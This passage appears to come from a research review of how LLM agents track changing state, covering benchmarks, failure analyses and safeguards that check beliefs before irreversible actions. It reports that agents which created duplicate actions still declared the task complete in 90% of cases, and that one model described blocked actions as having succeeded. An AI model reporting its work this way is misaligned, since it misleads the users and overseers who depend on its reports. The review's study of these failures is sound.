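In a long data analysis, the state consists of the filters, definitions and intermediate results currently in use. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents track this state, using 68 tasks of about 33 requests each. The agents wrote and ran Python code in a notebook that kept its variables from one request to the next.

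In one task, the agent analyzes Netflix's markets. In request 18, the user changes the cutoff for a "long" film for that question only. In request 24, the user asks about the current top markets from request 23, but with the scores from request 12, before the user introduced a penalty. To answer, the agent has to combine the recent list with the older scores and ignore the temporary cutoff.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average accuracy, at 48%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 44%. Average accuracy across the five models fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task. The agents did best when a request started a new analysis, worse when it updated one or made a temporary change, and worst when it restored an earlier version.

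Xu and colleagues then used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to sort the wrong answers by cause. Long-horizon errors made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's, with the other models in between. The largest group was cascading errors, in which the agent handled the current request correctly but started from a wrong earlier result. In other cases, it used the wrong version of the state. Failures to recall earlier information were less common. Human auditors largely agreed with Codex's sorting (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

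These percentages are a better measure of the damage the errors did than of how often the agents made them. One wrong table at request 5 can spoil ten later answers, and each counts as a failure. Unlike self-conditioning, such a cascade involves no new mistake. The original mistake may also have been an ordinary coding error.

Agents also took about four fewer steps per request late in a task than early. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents relied on earlier results and checked less. To see whether a fresh start would help, the researchers deleted the notebook's variables once during each task but kept the conversation. Accuracy then rose slightly on tasks that had been going badly or moderately well and fell substantially on those that had been going well.

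Xu and colleagues conclude that a reset removes corrupted results but also destroys good ones. This is plausible, but part of the pattern would appear even if the reset did nothing. Tasks selected for a bad run tend to go better on a second run, and those selected for a good run tend to go worse.

### Correct diagnoses and costly actions

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) scores an agent's beliefs and actions separately. The agent manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks. It has to infer six hidden conditions, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, from noisy signs such as waiting times for ships. Each week, it must write down what it thinks is happening before it places an order. Shipping a unit by sea costs $4 and takes three weeks, shipping by air costs $15 and takes one, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

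Deb and Krishnan compared each agent's costs with those of two programs. One follows a simple restocking rule and ignores the signs. The reference program sees the same information as the agent and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden condition. The skill score is:

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference program)

In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, Claude saved $562 and the reference program saved $2,169, so Claude's skill score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means the agent would have done better to ignore the signs.

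| Model | Hidden problems named | Average delay in weeks | Skill score | Runs cheaper than the simple rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models recognized problems about equally well, so recognition cannot explain the large differences in cost. DeepSeek beat the simple rule in more than half of its runs, but its average is negative because some of the other runs were very expensive.

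The agents noticed events but did too much or too little in response. When a canal closed for two weeks, DeepSeek correctly identified the closure but locked in its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 units, when 117 were already on the way and demand was about 20 a week. The costs continued after the canal reopened. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the runs in which freight prices spiked, it never locked in its rate, although it mentioned the spikes. Kim and colleagues' household agents also failed to act on what they knew. They often left an object behind even though they recognized a synonym for it.

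Some of these errors are harder to classify than Deb and Krishnan suggest. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 recognized that the port was congested, yet after two weeks with no stock it ordered nothing because 104 units were in transit, though the congestion was holding up many of them. Missing this indirect effect on deliveries is a belief error, but the test counts a belief as correct once the agent names the problem, without checking whether it understands how long the problem will last or what it will delay. The test also ignores false alarms, so an agent that reported all six conditions every week would get a perfect detection score.

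The reference program also had an advantage because it had the exact probabilities governing the hidden conditions, while the models had only a description in words. The models might have scored higher if they had been given those probabilities.

Deb and Krishnan also report that agents ran out of stock in 24% to 34% of the weeks in which they had correctly named a problem, compared with 11% to 19% of the weeks in which they had missed one. Recognizing a problem probably didn't cause the shortages, since severe problems are easier to notice and harder to prevent.

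### Hidden rules and changing conditions

Agents also have to cope when they don't know all the rules or when the rules change. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests this with a grid puzzle. The agent must collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the 5×5 area around it, sometimes with errors. Special tiles follow a rule the agent isn't told. They may produce a key if the agent has plenty of energy, or a hazard if it has little. Conditions change every 25 steps, the game moves the agent elsewhere every 50, and the agent's movement and sensing become less reliable or require more resources every 100.

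The table gives the percentage of games won, out of 50 for each grid size.

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B, without thinking | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With 50 games, each score has a standard error of up to seven points, so the order of the top models is unreliable. Even a perfect player might not win every game, because the grid starts with only two keys, and two special tiles each have at best a 50% chance of producing another. Even at 50%, there is a 25% chance that neither does, and the agent then needs to find a key in one of the grid's unrevealed cells.

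The study provides little evidence about changes in the agent's own abilities because these changes began at step 100. The four stronger models averaged only 23 to 85 steps in the games they won, so most of their wins probably came before the changes began.

GPT-5 mini did the most scanning and measuring early in the game and won in the fewest steps, though it didn't win the most games. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also found that disruption sometimes seemed to help. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it every ten steps, perhaps because this showed it more of the grid. But the researchers ran only five games for each setting, so chance could explain much of this effect. The win rates also don't separate belief errors, such as forgetting where the door was, from action errors, such as choosing a poor route.

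### Models that simulate the world for other agents

Developers can train agents in worlds that another language model simulates. The simulator has to report the result of each action to the agent and keep the state correct. If it reports that a booking succeeded but does not record the booking, the agent gets no sign of the error, and training may later penalize the agent for a correct action.

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the complete state of a simulated system, an action and the code that carries it out, so the models did not need to remember earlier steps. They had to predict the feedback message and every change to the state. When an action changed nothing, the models got the state right 99% to 100% of the time. ChatGPT had trouble with unchanged facts in 2023, but it had to list every fact, whereas these models only had to list changes.

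When an action changed something, the models got the new state completely right only 10–23% of the time. Thinking raised this to only 19–25%. Many of the errors did not show in the feedback message. For four of the models, the message was exactly right in 50–64% of the failures on actions with at least three changes.

Liu and colleagues describe a "state-change cliff", a point at which accuracy collapses as the number of changes grows. In their larger follow-up test, however, GPT-5.4's scores for one to six changes declined much as they would if each change had an independent 65% chance of being right:

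| Changes to the state | States fully correct (%) | Expected from independent errors (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65 | 65 |
| 2 | 37 | 42 |
| 3 | 23 | 27 |
| 4 | 13 | 18 |
| 5 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 |

With seven changes, accuracy rose to 24%. Liu and colleagues found a similar rise in the original test and traced it to repetitive actions, such as blocking a property's calendar for several days in a row. Accuracy therefore depends on the kind of change as well as the number of changes.

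Some answers also included values the models could not have known, such as the exact time the system records when a user enters a one-time password. In the original test, such values appeared in 28% of GPT-5.4's failures on actions with at least three changes. Excluding those cases would raise its accuracy on these actions only from 19% to about 25%, so most of the failures had other causes.

Liu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters for this task. It got 45% of all states right, compared with 42% for the best of the seven larger models without thinking. They did not train agents on faulty simulations, so it is unclear how much harm the silent errors would do.

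### Tasks that agents handle reliably

Agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. Wang and colleagues cite *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which measured a task's length by how long it takes a person and found that the length models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Agents could not have improved this much without making fewer state errors that can ruin a task, or recovering from more of them, though the measure doesn't separate state errors from other errors.

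Good design can also compensate for a model's mistakes. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues broke a task into tiny steps and used voting among answers to catch errors. The system in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) keeps the state outside the model's context and updates it with facts checked against the environment. This improved results on two standard agent tests.

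The clearest recent success is in avoiding repeated actions after a timeout. If an agent charges a customer and the connection times out, the charge may have gone through, so trying again could charge the customer twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models in such situations. When the agents could look up what had happened, frontier models checked before trying again, so in only 0.5% of cases did they repeat an action that had already succeeded. Weaker models did so in 18%. By comparison, retrying without checking in *UndoBench* (2026) duplicated the action in all 400 trials of five tasks that had no protection against repeats.

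The instructions in Li's test included a sentence telling agents to do everything exactly once. Without it, the weaker and faster models made more duplicates, but the strongest did just as well. Li compared models from the same period, so the gap suggests that better models make fewer state errors but does not measure progress over time.

Frontier models did much worse when checking could not show what had happened to a request. They created duplicates in 56% of cases when the original request was delayed, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice. Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of delayed requests. Until a delayed request arrives, every check gives the same result as if the request had been lost. An agent that retries after a lost request will therefore also retry after a delayed one, and the original will eventually arrive as a duplicate. Waiting helps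 only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

Across all models, agents that created a duplicate reported the task as completed in 90% of cases. They often had no way of knowing about the duplicate, but they could have listed the action as uncertain in their final report.

The remedy is to give each request a unique key so that the service can recognize and ignore repeats. When Li made keys available for every action that changed something, agents used them in 98% of cases, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

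## Does fragile state tracking justify distrust of agents?

The failures in these tests suggest an argument against trusting agents:

1. An agent can act reliably over many steps only if its beliefs about the current state are correct.
2. Irrelevant material and changed wording can make those beliefs wrong.
3. Real tasks contain plenty of both.
4. So nobody should rely on an agent's beliefs without checking them.

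The argument works only if such errors are common enough to matter in the agents people use, and each of its premises can be disputed.

### Can the agent just look again?

An agent that can open a file or query a database doesn't have to remember the contents. It needs a correct belief about them only when it acts, and it can get one by checking just before.

But agents often don't check whether an action worked. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) tested fifteen open-weight models on everyday, office and technical tasks. In some runs, the reply to an action left it unclear whether the action had worked. After 310 such replies, the agent first queried the state in 63 cases, first retried in 12, and did neither successfully in 235. The agents completed 67 of 180 tasks when the action had worked, about as many as in matched runs with clear replies (70 of 180), but only 14 of 180 when it had not. We would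 expect this pattern if agents assume success. The frontier models in Li's timeout experiment nearly always checked when they could, so the problem may be smaller in better models.

The agent also has to check the object it is about to act on, since looking into Box 1 doesn't show what is in Box 2. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) scores whether an agent's evidence concerns the same object and state as its next action. Sometimes there is nothing to check, as when a delayed request has not yet arrived.

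*Agent-BRACE* (2026) provides some direct evidence that better beliefs lead to better results. Its system learns to play text games partly through rewards for describing the state correctly. Without those rewards, its success rate fell from 79.3% to 75.3%, which was still better than the rival methods. The stock-management agents, however, identified problems and then ordered badly, so correct beliefs are not enough.

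### Which models lose track

The worst failures came from models that were old, small or run without thinking, such as ChatGPT in 2023 and Qwen3-8B with its ledger. Thinking protected Qwen3 models from their own earlier errors, and random names did little harm to Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning. The 2023 scores are therefore no reason to distrust an agent built on a current model.

Stronger models still make some of these mistakes. Irrelevant texts that resembled the question lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, and most of the best agents did somewhat worse on reworded tasks. But the error rate varies so much with the model and the task that no single figure applies to agents in general.

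### From toy worlds to real work

Real tasks contain irrelevant text and varied wording, but a model's score on a state-tracking test about boxes may not predict how well an agent will handle them.

Wu and Liu (2025) argue in *ProRAC* that models which cannot solve basic problems in well-defined worlds are even less likely to succeed in open-ended ones. This would follow if toy worlds were easier in every way, but models are often tested without tools that agents have in practice. A model that loses track of 2,048 warehouse operations when reasoning in words could write a short program to track them all correctly.

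Studies differ on how well ordinary tests predict agent performance. *APTBench* (2025) found that scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming correlated weakly, and mostly negatively, with scores on agent tasks such as repairing software. *PACE* (2026) suggests that carefully selected questions from cheaper tests might predict agent performance, because those tests also measure the planning, coding and verification that agent tasks require. Neither study measures state tracking separately from other abilities.

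*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning on synthetic agent tasks alone improved on three separate tests of customer service and tool use. Training only on code and search did not improve those scores. The synthetic tasks evidently taught the model something transferable, though not necessarily state tracking.

A more direct approach is to prevent state errors and see whether the agent does better. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* reports such an experiment with simulated airline customers, in which a program blocked booking changes that broke the airline's policy. Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 39% to 54%, and the share of its runs with wrongful changes fell from 54% to 35%. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, gained nothing because it rarely attempted forbidden changes. These errors therefore caused many of Qwen3-235B's failures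 but hardly any of Qwen3.6-35B's, a difference that a toy-world score alone would not have revealed.

The missing evidence is a comparison of state-tracking scores with success at real work across many models, with general ability held constant. Without it, researchers can use toy worlds to find ways an agent can fail, but not to predict reliably how often it will fail.

### Average accuracy and rare disasters

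These objections refute the claim that every belief must be checked. An agent that misremembers which folder contains a draft will usually discover the mistake before it does much harm. But there is still a strong case for checking a belief before an irreversible action that would do serious harm if the belief were false.

Average accuracy says little about such actions. Let *p* be the chance that the belief behind an action is wrong, and *L* the loss if it is. The average loss per action is:

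average of (p × L) = (average p) × (average L) + covariance of p and L

An accuracy score measures only the average of *p*. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and a mistake costs $1 in 990 of them and $10,000 in the other ten. At 99% accuracy, the agent makes ten mistakes, which could cost anywhere from $10 to $100,000 in total, depending on which actions they affect. If mistakes are equally likely on every action, the expected cost is about $1,010. The high end is plausible because agents often make payments, send messages or delete files at the end of a long task, when they have had the most chances to lose track.

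Small tests cannot rule out rare errors. If an agent makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate *p* could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This bound comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 consecutive correct answers.

### Do lost facts mean lost rules?

Yang and Ettinger drew a further conclusion from their test of ChatGPT. They compare the starting state of the boxes to rules set at the beginning of a conversation, and the later steps to occasions when a user permits an exception. Since ChatGPT lost track of the boxes, they urge caution about Constitutional AI, which they describe as putting human rules at the start of a prompt. (Anthropic's method of that name mainly uses written principles during training, and the box test says little about what a model learns there.)

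The comparison is weak because tracking a changing fact is a different task from following a fixed rule. To know whether Box 2 is open, ChatGPT had to work through the steps. A rule such as "answer in exactly three bullet points" stays unchanged in the prompt, so the model has nothing to update. It does have to apply the rule to each new request, which the box test did not measure. A model could do well on either task and still fail the other.

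In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested whether models remember a rule and whether they obey it. Each conversation began with a lasting instruction, such as the one about bullet points. Later requests on the same topic encouraged the model to break the rule, for example by asking for the pros and cons of several approaches. After 3 to 12 turns, the researchers made two copies of the conversation. In one, the model answered the next request, and in the other, it had to restate the rule.

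Seven models gave 875 answers, of which about 91% passed. The published percentages imply that 79 answers failed, and that in 70 of those (88.6%) the model could still restate the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the other models could also restate the rule in 27 of their 32. In some of the 70, the model may not have broken the rule, because the figures match a strict score under which an answer also failed if it didn't complete the user's request.

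The pass rate was 90.9% after three turns and 90.0% after twelve, so there was little sign that models forgot rules as the conversation grew. Models did slightly better at remembering facts (93.7%) than at following conditional rules (88.6%), but this gap is only about 1.7 standard errors. These facts stayed the same throughout, unlike the state of the boxes.

Coding agents show a similar pattern. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), agents that had broken a standing instruction once still followed it 55% of the time afterward. That would be surprising if they had lost track of the instruction.

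Strong models can also keep a rule over many turns. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* describes projects in which a user gives instructions over 44 turns and sometimes mentions a finished step again, as a trap. DeepSeek V4 Pro with thinking completed 16 of 32 projects without an error when the instructions didn't state that each step should happen only once, and all 32 when one sentence stating this rule was added.

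To test Yang and Ettinger's inference properly, researchers would have to put a changing fact and a fixed rule in the same conversations. They would then use separate copies of each conversation to test whether the model knows the current fact, can restate the rule, and obeys the rule. The inference would gain support if models that lost track of the fact also broke the rule more often in conversations of the same length and difficulty. Researchers could also let the user change the rule partway through, which would make the test more like the one with boxes.

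### Updating the state one action at a time

In ProRAC, Wu and Liu's system, a model works through a story one action at a time. The model first extracts the starting state, the list of actions and the question. For each action, it then receives only the current state, the action and a description of how the world works. It checks the action's preconditions and writes out the complete new state, which goes into the next call. In a last call, the model answers the question from the final state.

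Wu and Liu tested ProRAC with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. On short Blocksworld problems of up to five actions, all three models got every question right. Results were mixed on Handa and colleagues' benchmark, which has sequences of up to 19 actions. In one domain, ProRAC raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the effects of actions from 46% to 91%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 52% to 100%. But DeepSeek-V3 had reached 91% without ProRAC when given two worked examples in a single prompt. In another domain, ProRAC lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 85% to 60%.

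The method needs at least 21 calls for a sequence of 19 actions, and somebody has to write the description of the world and the examples. A mistake in one state carries over to all later states, so even at 99% accuracy per update, the state after 19 actions would be right only 83% of the time. Some errors came earlier, when a model listed a crate as being on a pallet but still listed the pallet as clear.

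### A separate reader and writer

*Statler* (Yoneda, Fang and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to robots. The system stores the state of a table of blocks in a structured text file. A reader model uses the file and the user's request to write code that moves the robot, and a writer model updates the file after an action. In one task, a clean block becomes dirty when it touches a dirty one, so the writer model has to record an indirect effect that the robot cannot see.

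The researchers compared Statler with an earlier system that worked from the history of commands and stored no state. Each task had 20 episodes of 5 to 16 requests. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Task | Single requests, without stored state | Single requests, Statler | Whole episodes, without stored state | Whole episodes, Statler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving blocks | 54 | 88 | 0 | 50 |
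| Keeping blocks clean | 68 | 82 | 0 | 40 |
| Comparing weights | 84 | 93 | 0 | 55 |

Statler helped most with requests that depended on earlier events. In block-moving tasks, it handled 83% of these requests correctly, compared with 31% for the earlier system. On a real robot, it completed four of ten episodes, while the earlier system completed two.

Even with Statler, an 88% success rate on single requests meant that half of the episodes failed. The system also needs an extra model call for every update, and the writer sometimes recorded that a block was clean or dirty when nothing had indicated either. The writer runs only when the reader's code calls it, so if the reader omits that line, the next action is based on an outdated state.

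### Summaries, tables and maps

Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) compared several forms of stored state in *State Design Matters*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters on a three-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle and several grid games.

Replacing the full history with a running summary of at most 25 tokens usually helped in Tower of Hanoi, where only the current position matters. It raised DeepSeek-R1 14B's score from 0.46 to 0.70 out of 1. But in a game that involved opening doors, the summary cut Qwen3-VL 32B's score from 0.80 to 0.40. Wong and colleagues also found that models sometimes recorded that they had picked up an object when they had not, then stopped early, treating the task as complete.

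Structured formats were less reliable than plain English. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 0.67 to 0.27 when a list of disks on each peg replaced a description in sentences. A grid of numbers caused other errors, such as reading the "−1" that marked an empty place as a disk.

In a game about finding and picking up objects, Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 0.24 with a text summary and 0.68 when it also drew its own map. Surprisingly, it scored 0.16 when a program supplied a correct map instead. Wong and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from drawing the map, though the model may also have found the program's format hard to read. In Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher with accurate summaries from a program (0.57) than with its own (0.49).

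Summaries shorten the prompt for each action, but they don't necessarily save money, because the system needs another model call at every step whose input is the full history.

### When the record is wrong

A correct record may not change what an agent does. In the 44-turn projects, researchers gave Qwen3-235B the state of the task in four ways. The table shows the percentage of 128 ten-step projects that the model completed without an error.

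| How the agent received the state | Without thinking | With thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only through the conversation | 38 | 80 |
| An accurate checklist | 55 | 80 |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84 | 88 |
| The instruction, plus a program that blocked forbidden steps | 98 | 95 |

When run without thinking, the agent sometimes repeated a step that the checklist marked as done. Blocking forbidden steps prevented this, but it made the agent dependent on the program's record. When the researchers corrupted that record about twice per project, the success rate fell from 98% to 41%. Falsely marking any one step as done made the project fail, because the agent then never carried out that step.

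The program reduced this risk by marking a step as done only when it had a receipt, whatever the agent claimed. But it was less reliable at matching requests to the right step when the requests used unfamiliar words. In 70 of 86 cases where an action was blocked, Qwen3.6-35B's reply read as though the action had gone through. An immediate notice of the refusal eliminated these misleading replies.

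Serval's exact reminders depended on a correct outside record in the same way.

### Checking before an irreversible act

Most safeguards so far maintain a description of the world, which may be wrong. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge*, trained one model to predict an action's preconditions and another to predict its effects. GPT-4 then compared the preconditions with a written description of the state. This can catch an impossible action, but only if the description is accurate. *StateMirror* (2026) instead checks the real workspace before a coding agent's command runs, testing conditions the command depends on, such as whether a file or software package exists.

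Checking everything would be slow, and some checks are unreliable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, therefore weigh the cost of a check against the damage that a false belief could do. Suppose an agent is about to send a parcel to a stored address that has a 10% chance of being out of date. Declining costs $10, a check costs $1, and the check gives the right answer 95% of the time. The agent sends the parcel if the check confirms the address and declines otherwise. If a wrong address means losing the whole parcel, the expected costs are:

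| Value of the parcel | Send it unchecked | Check first | Decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $15 | $1.50 | $2.48 | $10 |
| $500 | $50 | $4.90 | $10 |
| $5,000 | $500 | $27.40 | $10 |

The cost of checking first has three parts: $1 for the check, $1.40 for the 14% chance that it leads the agent to decline, and 0.5% of the parcel's value for the chance that it confirms a wrong address. The best choice is to send the cheap parcel, check the address for the $500 one, and decline to send the most expensive one. The last result assumes that declining costs $10 whatever the parcel is worth. A more reliable check could also make the most expensive parcel worth sending.

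A check is useful only if its result can change the decision. If the agent will send the parcel whatever the result, the check adds a dollar of cost without preventing any mistakes.

Wang and colleagues built a program that applies this reasoning before an agent changes anything. It lists the remembered facts that the action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and selects the checks that are worth the effort. When they varied only the potential loss, the program checked 0% of low-loss cases, 16% of medium-loss cases and 63% of high-loss cases.

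In 600 simulated cases, each run three times, the program let through no harmful action caused by a false memory, though that result is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5%. Without the program, agents acted harmfully in two-thirds of the cases, many of which the researchers had designed to contain outdated facts. Checking everything only reduced this to 24%, probably in part because some facts could not be checked and some checks gave wrong answers. In 7% of all runs, agents also did harm in ways the program was not built to catch, such as choosing the wrong action or misunderstanding the user.

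The drawback of this safety was that an approved action went ahead in only 44% of the cases, although overall task success rose from 68% to 74%. In another set of simulated apps, a simpler version of the program cut harmful actions from 36 to 15 in 190 cases, but task success fell from 35.5% to 28%.

The program can check only the facts it has listed. On unfamiliar tools, types of data and styles of language, it found 92% to 96% of the critical facts, and harmful actions got through in 8% to 15% of cases. Someone also has to estimate how bad each kind of mistake would be, and if the estimate is too low, the program will let a dangerous action through unchecked.
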